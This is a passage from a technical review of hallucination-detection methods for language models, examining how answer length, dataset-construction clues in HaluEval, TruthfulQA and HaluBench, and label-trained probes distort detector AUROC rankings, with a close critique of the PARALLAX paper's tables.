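A detector that scores only the final answer doesn't sum over the whole reasoning trace, but the reasoning still affects its scores. Cheng and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning often made errors harder to detect. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), which studies models that answer questions about images, finds that reasoning raised the probability of the answer's tokens on average. Longer traces went with lower confidence, so trace length doesn't explain the increase. The paper concludes that a high probability reflects the model's commitment to its own reasoning, not whether the answer is correct.

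### How length reorders detectors between datasets

Prompts often determine how much answer length can vary. Li and colleagues ask for only the option letter on multiple-choice questions and for step-by-step reasoning on mathematics problems. If every answer is a single token, sequence probability and perplexity rank the answers identically, and length has an AUROC of 0.5. On mathematics problems, perplexity averages over the whole solution, so the two detectors can rank answers very differently.

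*HalluCXR* (2026) tests models that interpret chest X-rays. Response length alone predicts hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.782 overall, but only 0.449 on targeted questions with short answers. A detector that depends on length could therefore lose its advantage on those questions even if the models' errors were no harder to recognise.

Answer length can change how detectors rank even when the prompt and labelling rule stay the same. The next table gives Janiak and colleagues' results for prompts that include examples, with answers labelled by the judge.

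| Model and detector | NQ-Open | SQuAD | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, semantic entropy | 0.730 | 0.741 | 0.849 |
| Llama, average length of samples | 0.730 | 0.716 | 0.716 |
| Mistral, semantic entropy | 0.734 | 0.698 | 0.765 |
| Mistral, average length of samples | 0.683 | 0.705 | 0.750 |

On Llama, average length ties with semantic entropy on NQ-Open but is 0.133 behind on TriviaQA. Refusals probably contribute to this difference, because they make up a much larger share of the hallucinations on NQ-Open. On Mistral, average length is 0.007 ahead on SQuAD and behind on the other two datasets, but that lead is too small to establish a reversal.

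A detector's score can correlate with answer length even if the detector doesn't measure length, because wrong answers may be both longer and less certain. *The First Token Knows* (2026) checks this for a detector based on the model's confidence in the first token of its answer. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the correlation between confidence and length was −0.13 to −0.16 across three models. Controlling for whether the answer was right weakened it to between −0.02 and −0.04. On TriviaQA, the same control weakened it only from −0.23 to −0.18 with Llama and from −0.25 to −0.17 with Mistral, so some of the relationship with length remained.

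Researchers can also compare right and wrong answers of similar length. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) does this for four models on HotpotQA and SQuAD, which lowers the AUROC of length alone to between 0.50 and 0.53. A detector that still scores well on these matched answers must be using something other than length. However, its AUROC on them may differ from its AUROC in real use, where wrong answers may well be longer.

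## Clues in answers supplied by the dataset

When a dataset supplies the answers, the wrong ones may be longer simply because its makers wrote them differently. A detector can then score well by recognising the makers' wording, even if it can't tell true answers from false ones. Wrong answers may also be longer when a model writes its own, but in that case the reason may be that the model is unsure or makes more claims.

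### Generated and supplied answers

HaluEval is a dataset that pairs each question with a right and a wrong answer. One question asks for the political party of the man who opened the Royal Spa Centre in 1972. The right answer is "Conservative" and the wrong one is "Labour Party". In a test on generated answers, researchers give the question to a model and label what it writes. In a test on supplied answers, they don't need a rule for labelling because the dataset includes the labels, so they give the model the question with one of the two answers and record its token probabilities or activations as it processes the text.

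Supplied answers put detectors at a disadvantage if they use only the model's own samples, as semantic entropy and EigenScore do. These detectors give "Conservative" and "Labour Party" the same score. If the test includes both answers, or picks one at random, the score is unrelated to the label and the expected AUROC is 0.5. The same detectors could still do well on the model's own answers.

Perplexity does give the two answers different scores, but these measure how predictable another writer's words are rather than the model's confidence in its own answer. SelfCheckGPT can compare a supplied answer with the model's samples, and P(True) can prompt the model to judge whether the answer is true. Probes could benefit most, because they train on labelled examples and can learn any difference in wording between right and wrong answers. Switching from generated to supplied answers could therefore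 move probes up a ranking and many sampling-based detectors down, even with the same questions.

### How researchers built HaluEval

For *HaluEval*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) took 10,000 questions and right answers from HotpotQA. They gave ChatGPT each question with its right answer and some relevant text, and told it to write a wrong answer that sounded plausible, for example by contradicting the text or misunderstanding the question. The prompt allowed "about 5 more words" than the right answer had. ChatGPT wrote two wrong answers to each question and then chose the more plausible one. This step compared wrong answers only with each other, so it couldn't remove a difference in style between the wrong answers as a group and the right ones.

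Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, found that the wrong answers average 11.2 words and the right ones 2.3, so ChatGPT often exceeded its length limit. They trained a simple classifier on six features of an answer's text, including length, negation and hedging. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.973 without access to the question or the reference answer.

Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja found in 2025 that labelling every answer longer than 27 characters as wrong classified 93.3% of HaluEval's question-answering examples correctly. When Li, Cheng and colleagues asked ChatGPT to judge the answers, it was right only 62.6% of the time. A model prompted to judge answers may not use a clue that a trained classifier easily learns, so a probe could outrank a self-assessment detector on HaluEval without being any better at recognising errors.

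Janiak and colleagues also noticed that HaluEval's wrong answers are longer than its correct ones, and took this as support for a fundamental link between wordiness and hallucination. HaluEval can't support that conclusion, because ChatGPT wrote the dataset's wrong answers under instructions that allowed extra words.

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* compares HaluEval with RAGTruth and the paper's own TRIVIA+, two datasets where models made errors without being told to. A fine-tuned classifier had an F1 score of 99.6% on HaluEval but only 66% to 69% on the other two. The wording of the answers doesn't explain the whole gap. F1, which here combines precision and recall in flagging wrong answers, also depends on the share of answers that are wrong, so flagging every answer would score 67% on HaluEval but only about 45% on RAGTruth. TRIVIA+ also has much longer passages.

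### PARALLAX and its text-only control

In PARALLAX, Hussain and Kantarcioglu argue that much of the reported progress in hallucination detection comes from clues in the datasets. They evaluated 22 detection methods using 12 models and six datasets, but ran all 22 methods on only one model, Llama-3.3-70B. On the other 11, they ran four methods on two datasets.

To measure these clues, they use a control that compares texts without using the tested model:

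$$s(r) = \cos\big(\mathrm{tfidf}(r_{\text{hal}}),\ \mathrm{tfidf}(r_{\text{ref}})\big).$$

Here $r_{\text{hal}}$ is the wrong answer and $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference answer. The function tfidf turns a text into a list of numbers, one for each word, with more weight on words that are frequent in the text but rare in the whole collection. The cosine is 1 when two texts use the same words in the same proportions and 0 when they share none. "Conservative" and "Labour Party" score 0, while "U.S. Highway 60" and "U.S. Highway 70" score between 0 and 1.

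The control's AUROC is 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on a set of legal questions, 0.71 on the medical dataset MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. The control needs the reference answer, which a detector never receives, and wrong answers usually differ from the reference. A high AUROC therefore doesn't prove that the dataset contains a clue a detector could use. The formula also gives only one number for each pair of answers, and Hussain and Kantarcioglu don't explain how they obtained a separate score for each answer.

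The classifier built by Namjoo and colleagues provides better evidence because it uses only the answer. Its AUROC is 0.973 on HaluEval, 0.821 on MedHallu and 0.715 on a revised version of TruthfulQA.

The next table gives PARALLAX's main results for Llama-3.3-70B. DRIFT is a new probe by Hussain and Kantarcioglu that reads activations from four upper layers and uses the changes between them. HaMI is another trained detector, which uses several sampled answers.

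| Method | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| HaMI | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.87 |
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| PRISM | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Activation variance | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| P(True) | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| EigenScore | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
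| Text-only control | 0.98 | 0.69 | – | 0.77 |

DRIFT leads SAPLMA by 0.42 on HaluEval, but on the other three datasets the two are within about 0.02 of each other. EigenScore performs at chance on three of the four datasets, as expected for a detector that ignores the supplied answer.

#### What happened with live answers

Hussain and Kantarcioglu also tested DRIFT on answers that Llama generated to HaluEval's questions. Its AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62, and they attribute most of the original score to clues in the supplied text. However, they don't describe how they labelled the new answers, and mistaken labels could have lowered the AUROC. The new test also replaced ChatGPT's deliberate errors with Llama's unintended ones, which may be harder to detect for reasons other than wording. So the clues may account for only part of the fall.

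The prompt could also have added a clue. Hussain and Kantarcioglu write that HaluEval presents the right and wrong answers together, and their diagram shows a prompt with each answer labeled as correct or hallucinated. In the original HaluEval test, however, the model was given only one answer, chosen at random. The unusual prompt may explain why SAPLMA, which reads the activations of the last token, scored only 0.54 on a dataset where counting words works well.

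### Checking PARALLAX against its own tables

Several statements in the text of PARALLAX don't match its tables.

| Statement in the text | Results in the tables |
|---|---|
| All methods score between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth | Activation variance scores 0.78 and PRISM 0.39 |
| The control scores about 0.50 on RAGTruth and HaluBench | It scores 0.77 on HaluBench and has no result for RAGTruth |
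| MIND, HaloScope, ACT, SEPs and HalluShift score between 0.49 and 0.62 on HaluBench | Three of them score 0.67, and HalluShift scores 0.31 |

The RAGTruth test may have used only 100 answers, a fifth of the sample. Even with so few, a score of 0.78 would be more than four standard errors above chance, while 0.39 would be less than two below it. The score of 0.78 is therefore too large to dismiss as noise, but it comes from the same activation-variance detector whose 0.27 on TruthfulQA was hard to explain.

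The control's score on HaluBench matters more because Hussain and Kantarcioglu treat that dataset as free of wording clues. The score in the table is 0.77, higher than on TruthfulQA, whereas a score of 0.50 would support them. Elsewhere, they use the 0.77 to calculate DRIFT's lead over the control.

An appendix that verifies the highest scores also contradicts the main table. It gives DRIFT an AUROC of 0.89 on MedHallu, compared with 0.55 in the main table, and 0.91 instead of 0.96 on HaluEval. A detector trained on deliberately corrupted answers has an AUROC of 0.97 on HaluEval in the appendix and 0.54 in the main table. Hussain and Kantarcioglu don't explain these differences, so readers can't tell which results are right.

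#### Where HaluBench's answers come from

Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe HaluBench as freely generated answers labelled by a language model. The dataset's own paper gives a different account. Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues (2024), in *Lynx*, assembled its 14,900 examples from six sources:

- **HaluEval** supplied 10,000 examples.
- **DROP, FinanceBench, COVID-QA and PubMedQA** supplied 1,000 examples each. Half of these have the original right answer, and the other half have a version that GPT-4o changed slightly to make it wrong.
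- **RAGTruth** supplied 900 examples, 160 of them hallucinations.

HaluBench consists mostly of supplied answers with deliberate errors. If Hussain and Kantarcioglu drew their 500 examples at random, about two thirds came from HaluEval. On the HaluEval part of HaluBench, Namjoo and colleagues' classifier has an AUROC of 0.971 without using the question or passage.

Another PARALLAX result points to a simple clue. On HaluBench, the best detector did about as well with 20 training examples as with the full training set. On TruthfulQA, DRIFT and SAPLMA needed about 250 examples to get close to their best scores. Hussain and Kantarcioglu suggest that the model's upper layers make errors in HaluBench easy to learn, but a difference in answer length would also be easy to learn from 20 examples. They could separate the two explanations by testing only the answers that GPT-4o had changed slightly,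 where length should help less.

#### Natural answers from other models

RAGTruth is different because its errors are natural. *RAGTruth* (2024) collected nearly 18,000 answers that models had written from retrieved text, and people marked the unsupported words. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) names the six models that wrote the question-answering part: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Mistral-7B and three versions of Llama-2. None of these is among PARALLAX's 12 models, so Llama-3.3-70B was reading other models' answers here too, although Hussain and Kantarcioglu call RAGTruth a live-generation dataset.

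Mixing answers from several authors, like mixing languages, can create a clue to which answers are hallucinated, even when nobody inserts errors deliberately. In RAGTruth's question-answering part, 4.4% of GPT-4's answers contain a hallucination, compared with 51.2% of Llama-2-7B's. A detector that only recognised which model wrote each answer, and used that model's hallucination rate as the risk score, would have an AUROC of 0.72.

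#### Which conclusions survive

PARALLAX's main warning about HaluEval holds up, because Namjoo and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a classifier that doesn't need the reference answer. High scores on HaluEval are weak evidence that a detector can recognise errors.

SAPLMA and DRIFT may work on live answers, but the claim that they do so reliably is unsupported because it depends on HaluBench. PARALLAX's only clearly live result is DRIFT's 0.62. PARALLAX also doesn't show that most older detectors fail in real use, because those that rely only on the model's own samples had little chance of succeeding on supplied answers.

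PARALLAX's description of RAGTruth as an unsolved problem is too strong. In the OpenHalDet comparison, SAPLMA scored 0.78 and PRISM 0.80 on RAGTruth with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.46 and 0.39 in PARALLAX. Reversing the direction of the detectors' scores would raise the PARALLAX figures only to 0.54 and 0.61, so it can't explain the gap. The two studies used different models, labels and answers, so the gap can't be attributed to supplied answers alone.

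### Picking TruthfulQA's right option without the question

TruthfulQA's makers wrote its reference answers for scoring free-text replies. They explain in *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* that many of these answers paraphrase one another so that a correct reply would be likely to match one. They also released a multiple-choice version with one right option and four or five wrong ones, and there the paraphrases became a clue to the right option.

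Turner and Kurzeja showed how to use this clue with two rules. The first rejects any option that implies another option. If "Jesus turned water into wine" is true, "water can be turned into wine" is also true, so the first can't be the only right option. The second rule picks the odd one out. They estimated that the two rules together could reach 79.6% accuracy on 256 questions, compared with 22.4% for random guessing. A program that had a language model apply the rules without seeing the questions reached 66.6%.

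The dataset's creators responded with a version that has one true and one false option for each question. They chose the false options by hand and kept them similar to the true ones in length and format where possible. They argued that models probably hadn't been using the old clue, because nearly all of them scored higher on the new version. This is weak evidence, since random guessing scores 50% when there are only two options.

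The revised version still contains clues. Namjoo and colleagues' classifier picks out true answers with 68.9% accuracy, mostly by using negation as a cue. According to the project page for *Judging by the Cover*, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. The word "nothing" appears in 61 true answers and no false ones. Negation is more common in true answers partly because the natural answer to a question about a myth is often "No" or "Nothing happens".

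*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that popular multiple-choice questions can often be answered from the options alone. On the revised TruthfulQA, a fine-tuned model with 4 billion parameters reached 83% without seeing the questions. But it may have used knowledge as well as wording, since a model can identify "cracking your knuckles causes arthritis" as false without the question.

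#### Reversing the clues

Namjoo and colleagues tested whether classifiers trained on TruthfulQA depend on these clues. They had a language model write 131 new pairs in which the false answer was longer, hedged and opened with a negation, while the true answer was a short positive statement. They then trained classifiers, similar to probes, on several models' internal representations of TruthfulQA answers and tested whether the classifiers could pick the true answer in each new pair.

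The classifier that used Llama-3.2-3B was right on 26.7% of these pairs, below the 50% expected from guessing. On 131 pairs that the language model wrote without attention to style, it was right on 63.4%. The classifier had apparently learned some of TruthfulQA's wording, which became misleading when the clues were reversed.

Namjoo and colleagues removed the most revealing pairs from TruthfulQA, keeping 476 of 790, which reduced their text classifier's AUROC from 0.715 to 0.528. Training on this subset raised the Llama classifier's accuracy on the reversed pairs to 45.0%, compared with an average of 24.2% for random subsets of the same size. But removing these pairs also changed the mix of topics. Only six of 22 questions about superstitions and three of 16 about nutrition remained, so a detector's score could change because the questions are different.

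#### Why generated answers avoid these clues

The odd-one-out rule works only when all the options are visible, so it can help a model choose between them but not a detector that scores one answer at a time. Clues such as negation can also affect tests that supply single answers, because a probe can learn that true answers often start with "No".

When the tested model writes the answers, the detector has no options to compare, and both right and wrong answers come from the same model and prompt. The detector never sees the dataset's false answers, so their wording can't help it. The OpenHalDet and HaloScope results on TruthfulQA come from generated answers, so these clues can't explain why detectors rank differently there than on TriviaQA.

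Generated answers can still contain patterns that help show whether they are true. On TruthfulQA, an answer that opens with "No" may be more likely to be true because so many of the questions are about myths. But an operator whose users ask similar questions could use that pattern. The extra words in HaluEval's wrong answers would not help the operator, because they come from the instructions given to ChatGPT.

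### Controls for wording clues

#### Text-only classifiers

Researchers can train a classifier on the answers' text alone, using the same training and test split as for the detectors. Both answers to a question should go in the same set, as in the tests by Namjoo and colleagues. A high AUROC shows that wording can predict the labels, but a low one doesn't rule out clues, because the classifier may have missed them and some appear only when an answer is read with its question. Researchers also have to rewrite the lists of negations and hedging words for other languages.

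Comparing a detector's AUROC with the classifier's isn't enough to show whether the detector uses the same clue, because two methods can have the same AUROC and rank the answers quite differently. Hussain and Kantarcioglu flag a detector as affected if its AUROC is within 0.05 of their control's. By this rule they should flag DRIFT on TruthfulQA, where it scores 0.73 and the control 0.69, but they treat its score as genuine. A better check is to group answers that the text-only classifier scores similarly and calculate the detector's AUROC within each group.

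#### Shuffled labels

Hussain and Kantarcioglu shuffled the test labels 30 times without retraining the detector, and the AUROC averaged about 0.50. This shows that the original score wasn't due to chance, but not whether the detector relied on the answers' truth or their wording, because shuffling breaks the labels' link to both.

Shuffling the labels is more informative for the text-only classifier. Namjoo and colleagues randomly swapped the labels within TruthfulQA pairs, repeating the test 10,000 times. The AUROC averaged 0.497 with a standard deviation of 0.017, so the classifier's score of 0.715 with the original labels is strong evidence of a clue in the text.

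#### Answers without questions

Researchers can also retrain and test a probe on the answers without their questions or passages. If its AUROC hardly changes, the probe's scores probably don't depend on whether the answer fits the question. The test works best with short answers such as "Conservative", which nobody can judge without the question. A full sentence may contain enough information for the model to recognise it as false even without the question.

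A stricter version would pair every answer with two questions, one it answers correctly and one it doesn't. For example, "Conservative" would be right for one politician and wrong for another. Each answer would then appear equally often with both labels, so a classifier that saw only the answers would score 0.5. Researchers would need to choose the second question carefully, because an obvious mismatch would give the detector a new clue.

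## Detectors trained and tested on different datasets

A probe can learn a dataset's peculiarities even when the tested model writes its own answers. Most researchers train a probe on one part of a dataset and test it on another, so anything the two parts share can raise the probe's AUROC. Perplexity and semantic entropy learn nothing from the dataset, so they don't have this advantage. A table that ranks them beside probes therefore compares detectors for operators who have no labelled answers with detectors for operators who have hundreds of labelled answers to similar questions.

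### What a probe learns from its own dataset

A probe that only distinguishes law questions from health questions can score well if the model gets most of the law questions wrong and most of the health questions right. On a second dataset where the two error rates are swapped, an AUROC of 0.80 would become 0.20.

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a probe can predict errors from the question alone. With Mistral-7b-instruct on TriviaQA, a probe applied to the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, had an AUROC of 0.76. Since there was no answer yet to judge, the probe may have detected types of question that the model often gets wrong, or a more general sign that the model doesn't know something.

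Answer format matters because a probe reads particular tokens. In the same test, a probe on the last token of the whole response scored 0.71, and one on the last token of the answer scored 0.85. These are the same token in the response "Hartford" but different tokens in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". A probe trained on the last token of long responses would therefore read a different kind of token in short ones.

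In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) collected both short and long answers by asking for either a brief reply or a complete sentence. The long answers were about six times as long as the short ones. But they labelled short answers by word overlap and long ones with GPT-4, so testing whether a probe transfers from long answers to short ones would also require labelling both by the same rule. Otherwise, a probe could score better by learning one rule's mistakes and lose that advantage under the other rule.

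Probes learn about answers as well as questions. Orgad and colleagues also used them to choose among 30 sampled answers to the same question. On TriviaQA questions that the model usually got wrong but sometimes got right, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points in some cases. All 30 answers share a topic, so the probe must have used something about the answers themselves. However, the probe was also trained on TriviaQA, so this result doesn't show whether it would work on other datasets.

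### Labels behind the method names

The name of a method doesn't reveal how many labels an implementation used. Kossen and colleagues designed the semantic entropy probe to need no labels for right and wrong answers. They sample ten answers to each training question, calculate the semantic entropy, and divide the questions into a low and a high group. The dividing line $\gamma$ makes the entropies within each group as similar as possible:

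$$\gamma^* = \arg\min_\gamma \left[\sum_{j:\,H_j<\gamma}(H_j-\bar H_{\text{low}})^2 + \sum_{j:\,H_j\geq\gamma}(H_j-\bar H_{\text{high}})^2\right],$$

where $H_j$ is the entropy for question $j$ and the bars mark group averages. Entropies of 0, 0.33, 1.36 and 1.61 would split between the second and the third. A linear classifier then learns to predict the group from the activations for a single answer, so it needs no extra samples in use.

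Li and colleagues train the semantic entropy probe on hallucination labels instead of semantic entropy. They also train MIND on hallucination labels, because they consider its original labelling method too closely tied to its original setting. Their overview table still lists MIND as unsupervised and the semantic entropy probe as trained on semantic entropy. For HaloScope, they try up to 15 values for the number of directions, both signs of the score and 17 cut-offs, and keep the settings with the best AUROC on the labelled training answers.

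| Detector | Original design | Li and colleagues | Hussain and Kantarcioglu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy probe | semantic entropy, no correctness labels | hallucination labels | semantic entropy |
| MIND | labels produced automatically | hallucination labels | labels produced from entropy |
| HaloScope | unlabelled answers, plus 100 labelled questions for settings | provisional labels, with settings chosen on all labelled training answers | unlabelled answers |
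| CCS | pairs of opposite statements | the same, plus labels to settle the direction | not tested |

The last column's entry for the semantic entropy probe follows Hussain and Kantarcioglu's description of the method. They call the probe label-free in their main text but list it as needing labels in their table of costs.

On TruthfulQA with Llama-3.3-70B, MIND scores 0.83 when Li and colleagues train it on hallucination labels, but 0.53 in Hussain and Kantarcioglu's version. The second study used supplied answers, which could also lower the score. But SAPLMA, which both groups trained on labels, has scores that differ by only 0.06 between the studies, so the labels probably account for much of MIND's gap.

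In the study by Li and colleagues, the semantic entropy probe has an AUROC of 0.77 on TruthfulQA with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.55 for semantic entropy itself. A probe that had only learned to imitate semantic entropy would be unlikely to beat it by so much. With Qwen3-8B, however, both have an AUROC of 0.58, so training on labels doesn't always help.

#### Activations or labels?

Li and colleagues conclude that more access to a model raises the best achievable AUROC but doesn't guarantee better detection. Separating their trained white-box detectors from the others suggests that labels matter more than access. The next table gives new averages from their results on the eight question-answering datasets. The trained detectors are SAPLMA, MIND, PRISM, the semantic entropy probe and ICR Probe, which tracks how activations change between layers. The other white-box detectors are EigenScore,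 CCS and HaloScope.

| Tested model | White-box, trained on labels | Other white-box | Grey-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.764 | 0.594 | 0.684 | 0.702 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.705 | 0.597 | 0.691 | 0.688 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.711 | 0.589 | 0.656 | 0.615 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.713 | 0.594 | 0.649 | 0.621 |

On every model, the trained white-box detectors do best and the other white-box detectors do worst, behind methods that use only text. The doubtful HaloScope results for the two Llama models don't change this order. Labels don't guarantee good performance, since ICR Probe uses them and averages only about 0.60.

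Hussain and Kantarcioglu report results for two detectors that both use the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens. The average log-probability has an AUROC of 0.51 on TruthfulQA and 0.56 on HaluBench. A classifier trained on several statistics of the log-probabilities, such as their minimum and variance, scores 0.62 and 0.76. Some of the gain may come from the extra statistics, and some from wording clues in the supplied answers. Even so, comparisons between likelihood-based detectors and probes would be fairer if both received the same training.

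Hu and colleagues' method, HARP, also trains on labelled answers from the test dataset, but in their results table they compare it mostly with detectors that need no training. On NQ-Open with Llama-3.1-8B, HARP scores 0.89 and the next best detector in the table scores 0.63. A classifier they trained on the same number of ordinary activation features, without HARP's projection, scored 0.70. With Qwen-2.5-7B, that classifier scored 0.63, below perplexity at 0.77. Training on labels may therefore explain part of HARP's lead, but not all of it.

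In Du and colleagues' experiments, extra labels made little difference. A classifier trained with a label for every training answer reached 0.81 on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.79 for HaloScope. With about 204 test questions, that gap is too small to show which method is better.

### Testing probes on other datasets

Orgad and colleagues tested how well probes transfer between ten datasets, including trivia, mathematics, film reviews and sentences with ambiguous pronouns. For each test dataset, they chose the layer and token that worked best on it, then trained probes at that layer and token on the other datasets. They reported the larger of the AUROC and one minus the AUROC. Both choices favour the transferred probes because they require labels from the test dataset, which an operator might not have.

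Most transferred probes scored above 0.5, which at first suggests a signal common to all the datasets. Orgad and colleagues then subtracted the AUROC of a simple likelihood-based detector, the lowest token score within the answer itself. The transferred probes rarely came out ahead. Probes trained on the test dataset did much better than this detector with Mistral-7b-instruct:

| Dataset | Likelihood-based detector | Probe trained on the same dataset |
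|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| WinoBias (ambiguous pronouns) | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| Mathematics | 0.71 | 0.92 |

The exceptions were datasets that require similar skills. Probes transferred between TriviaQA, HotpotQA and questions about film roles, which all test factual recall, and between datasets that test common-sense reasoning. Transfer between TriviaQA and mathematics was better in one direction than the other, and Orgad and colleagues could not explain why.

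They infer that the transferred probes probably relied on information already in the token scores. The difference in AUROC doesn't establish this, because two detectors with the same AUROC can catch different errors. Researchers could check by comparing the probes' scores for answers with similar token scores.

#### Better transfer between factual datasets

Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFT*, report much better transfer. Their detector, which is unrelated to the DRIFT of Hussain and Kantarcioglu, is a small neural network that reads activations from a middle layer. They trained it on one of four datasets and tested it on the others. The datasets were TriviaQA, NQ-Open, WebQuestions (questions about named people and places, for example) and MMLU-Pro (professional and academic multiple-choice questions). They used layer 19 of Qwen-2.5-7B for every test dataset instead of choosing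 a layer for each.

Most of the transferred detectors had an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.93 with access to the answer, and between 0.72 and 0.88 with access to only the question. Semantic entropy, which needs no training, scored between 0.74 and 0.81 on the same datasets. Some transferred detectors therefore clearly beat semantic entropy, but others may have no advantage over it.

The results don't necessarily contradict those of Orgad and colleagues. All four datasets consist of closed-book questions, three of the datasets are factual, and GPT-4o labelled the answers in all four. Orgad and colleagues also found transfer between factual datasets. Hu and colleagues report that HARP did almost as well on NQ-Open when trained on TriviaQA as when trained on NQ-Open.

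The good results from questions alone suggest that much of what transfers is a sign of whether the model knows the answer, rather than whether a particular answer is true. Another experiment by Orgad and colleagues also suggests this. On TriviaQA, their probes had AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90 for identifying questions to which a model gave more than ten different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions on which it repeated the same wrong answer in at least half of the samples. These figures measure how well a probe separates one type of question from all the others, including other errors, so they don't show how well it separates repeated errors from right answers. But a probe that has learned mainly to recognise guessing would probably do worse on TruthfulQA's misconceptions.

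#### Training on entropy instead of labels

Kossen and colleagues found that semantic entropy probes transfer better to new datasets than probes trained to predict whether an answer is correct. They argue that semantic entropy is a property of the model, so the model's activations should encode it more directly than truth, which depends on facts outside the model. A probe trained on correctness may also learn which topics the model gets wrong in the training dataset.

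A misconception that the model repeats in all ten samples has a semantic entropy of 0, so this training teaches the probe to treat it as safe. The four datasets used to test the probe (TriviaQA, SQuAD, NQ-Open and the biomedical BioASQ) were not designed to provoke misconceptions, so good transfer between them doesn't show that the probe would work on TruthfulQA. The version by Li and colleagues uses hallucination labels, which could correct this weakness but also remove the reason to expect better transfer.

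Li and colleagues describe PRISM as a way to make trained detectors work across subject areas, but they train and test it separately on each dataset. Its high rank in their tables therefore doesn't show whether it achieves that aim.

Du and colleagues tested a more limited kind of transfer. They found HaloScope's main directions on TriviaQA, used them to sort TruthfulQA answers into likely true and likely false ones, and then trained the final classifier on those TruthfulQA answers. The AUROC on TruthfulQA was 0.76, compared with 0.79 when the directions also came from TruthfulQA. This shows that the directions transfer, but it doesn't test whether a finished detector would.

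### The transfer table in PARALLAX

Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained their DRIFT probe on each of six datasets and tested it on all six. Each row below is a training dataset and each column a test dataset. The last row gives the probe's AUROC in the paper's main results, where training and test answers came from the same dataset.

| Trained on | HaluEval | MedHallu | TruthfulQA | Legal | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
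|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.640 | 0.499 | 0.602 | 0.504 | 0.507 | 0.725 |
| MedHallu | 0.489 | 0.401 | 0.482 | 0.531 | 0.507 | 0.327 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.517 | 0.518 | 0.595 | 0.480 | 0.522 | 0.586 |
| Legal | 0.592 | 0.501 | 0.496 | 0.478 | 0.464 | 0.346 |
| RAGTruth | 0.452 | 0.516 | 0.501 | 0.464 | 0.437 | 0.307 |
| HaluBench | 0.560 | 0.519 | 0.595 | 0.481 | 0.522 | 0.804 |
| Main results | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.91 |

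Of the 30 transfers between different datasets, 21 score between 0.45 and 0.55. The best, from HaluEval to HaluBench, scores 0.725. Hussain and Kantarcioglu say probes transfer well between datasets built the same way, and give this pair as their example. But they classify HaluEval as a dataset of supplied answers and HaluBench as one of live answers. RAGTruth, the other dataset they classify as live, gives the worst transfer to HaluBench, at 0.307.

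The overlap between HaluEval and HaluBench is a better explanation. About two thirds of HaluBench comes from HaluEval, so both datasets contain many answers that ChatGPT wrote under the same instructions. The samples used with the probe probably shared few questions, though. If the HaluEval sample covered 250 of its 10,000 questions, only about eight of the roughly 336 HaluEval examples in a random HaluBench sample would repeat one of them. Similarities in how the answers were written, such as long wrong answers, are therefore a more likely cause than memorised questions.

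The probe does better on HaluBench than on HaluEval itself, where it scores 0.640, and the overlap doesn't explain why. The prompts might explain it. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe HaluEval prompts that contain both the right and the wrong answer, which could hide a difference in length that is obvious when each answer appears alone.

Three transfers to HaluBench score between 0.307 and 0.346. If the test used 100 answers, these scores are about three standard errors below chance. The probes had apparently learned a signal that is reversed on HaluBench. For example, a probe that had learned to treat long answers as unlikely to be hallucinated would do badly there. The reporting rule that Orgad and colleagues used would turn these scores into 0.65 to 0.69, making the transfers look successful.

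#### Faults in the table

The table may be unreliable. The AUROCs on its diagonal, where a probe is trained and tested on the same dataset, should match the main results, but all six are lower, by 0.32 on HaluEval. Hussain and Kantarcioglu don't explain the difference. The transfer test may have used different settings or answers.

The rows for the probes trained on TruthfulQA and HaluBench also look suspiciously alike, with AUROCs that differ by no more than 0.001 on MedHallu, TruthfulQA, Legal and RAGTruth. Probes trained on different datasets should rarely agree so closely on four test sets, so one row may contain results that belong to the other.

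If the figures are roughly right, changing the training data is enough to reverse a ranking. On HaluBench, P(True), which needs no training, scores 0.60. DRIFT scores 0.91 there when trained on HaluBench itself, but 0.586 when trained on TruthfulQA. On TruthfulQA, DRIFT leads P(True) by 0.05 in the main results but trails it by 0.08 when trained on HaluBench.

### One truth signal or several

Researchers disagree about how to interpret poor transfer. Models may have a general truth signal, but probes trained on a single dataset may give it too little weight and rely on easier clues instead. Orgad and colleagues cite Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark among those who have argued for such a signal, but conclude that models have several signals, each specific to a skill such as recalling facts or reasoning about everyday situations.

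Bhatnagar and colleagues trained one detector on all four of their datasets, and it did well on each. They take this as evidence that the detector learned features common to all four. But the training data included answers from every test dataset, so the detector could have learned a separate signal for each.

Even a simple linear probe can combine unrelated signals. If an activation has the same normal spread for right and wrong answers, and their averages are $d$ standard deviations apart, its AUROC is

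$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

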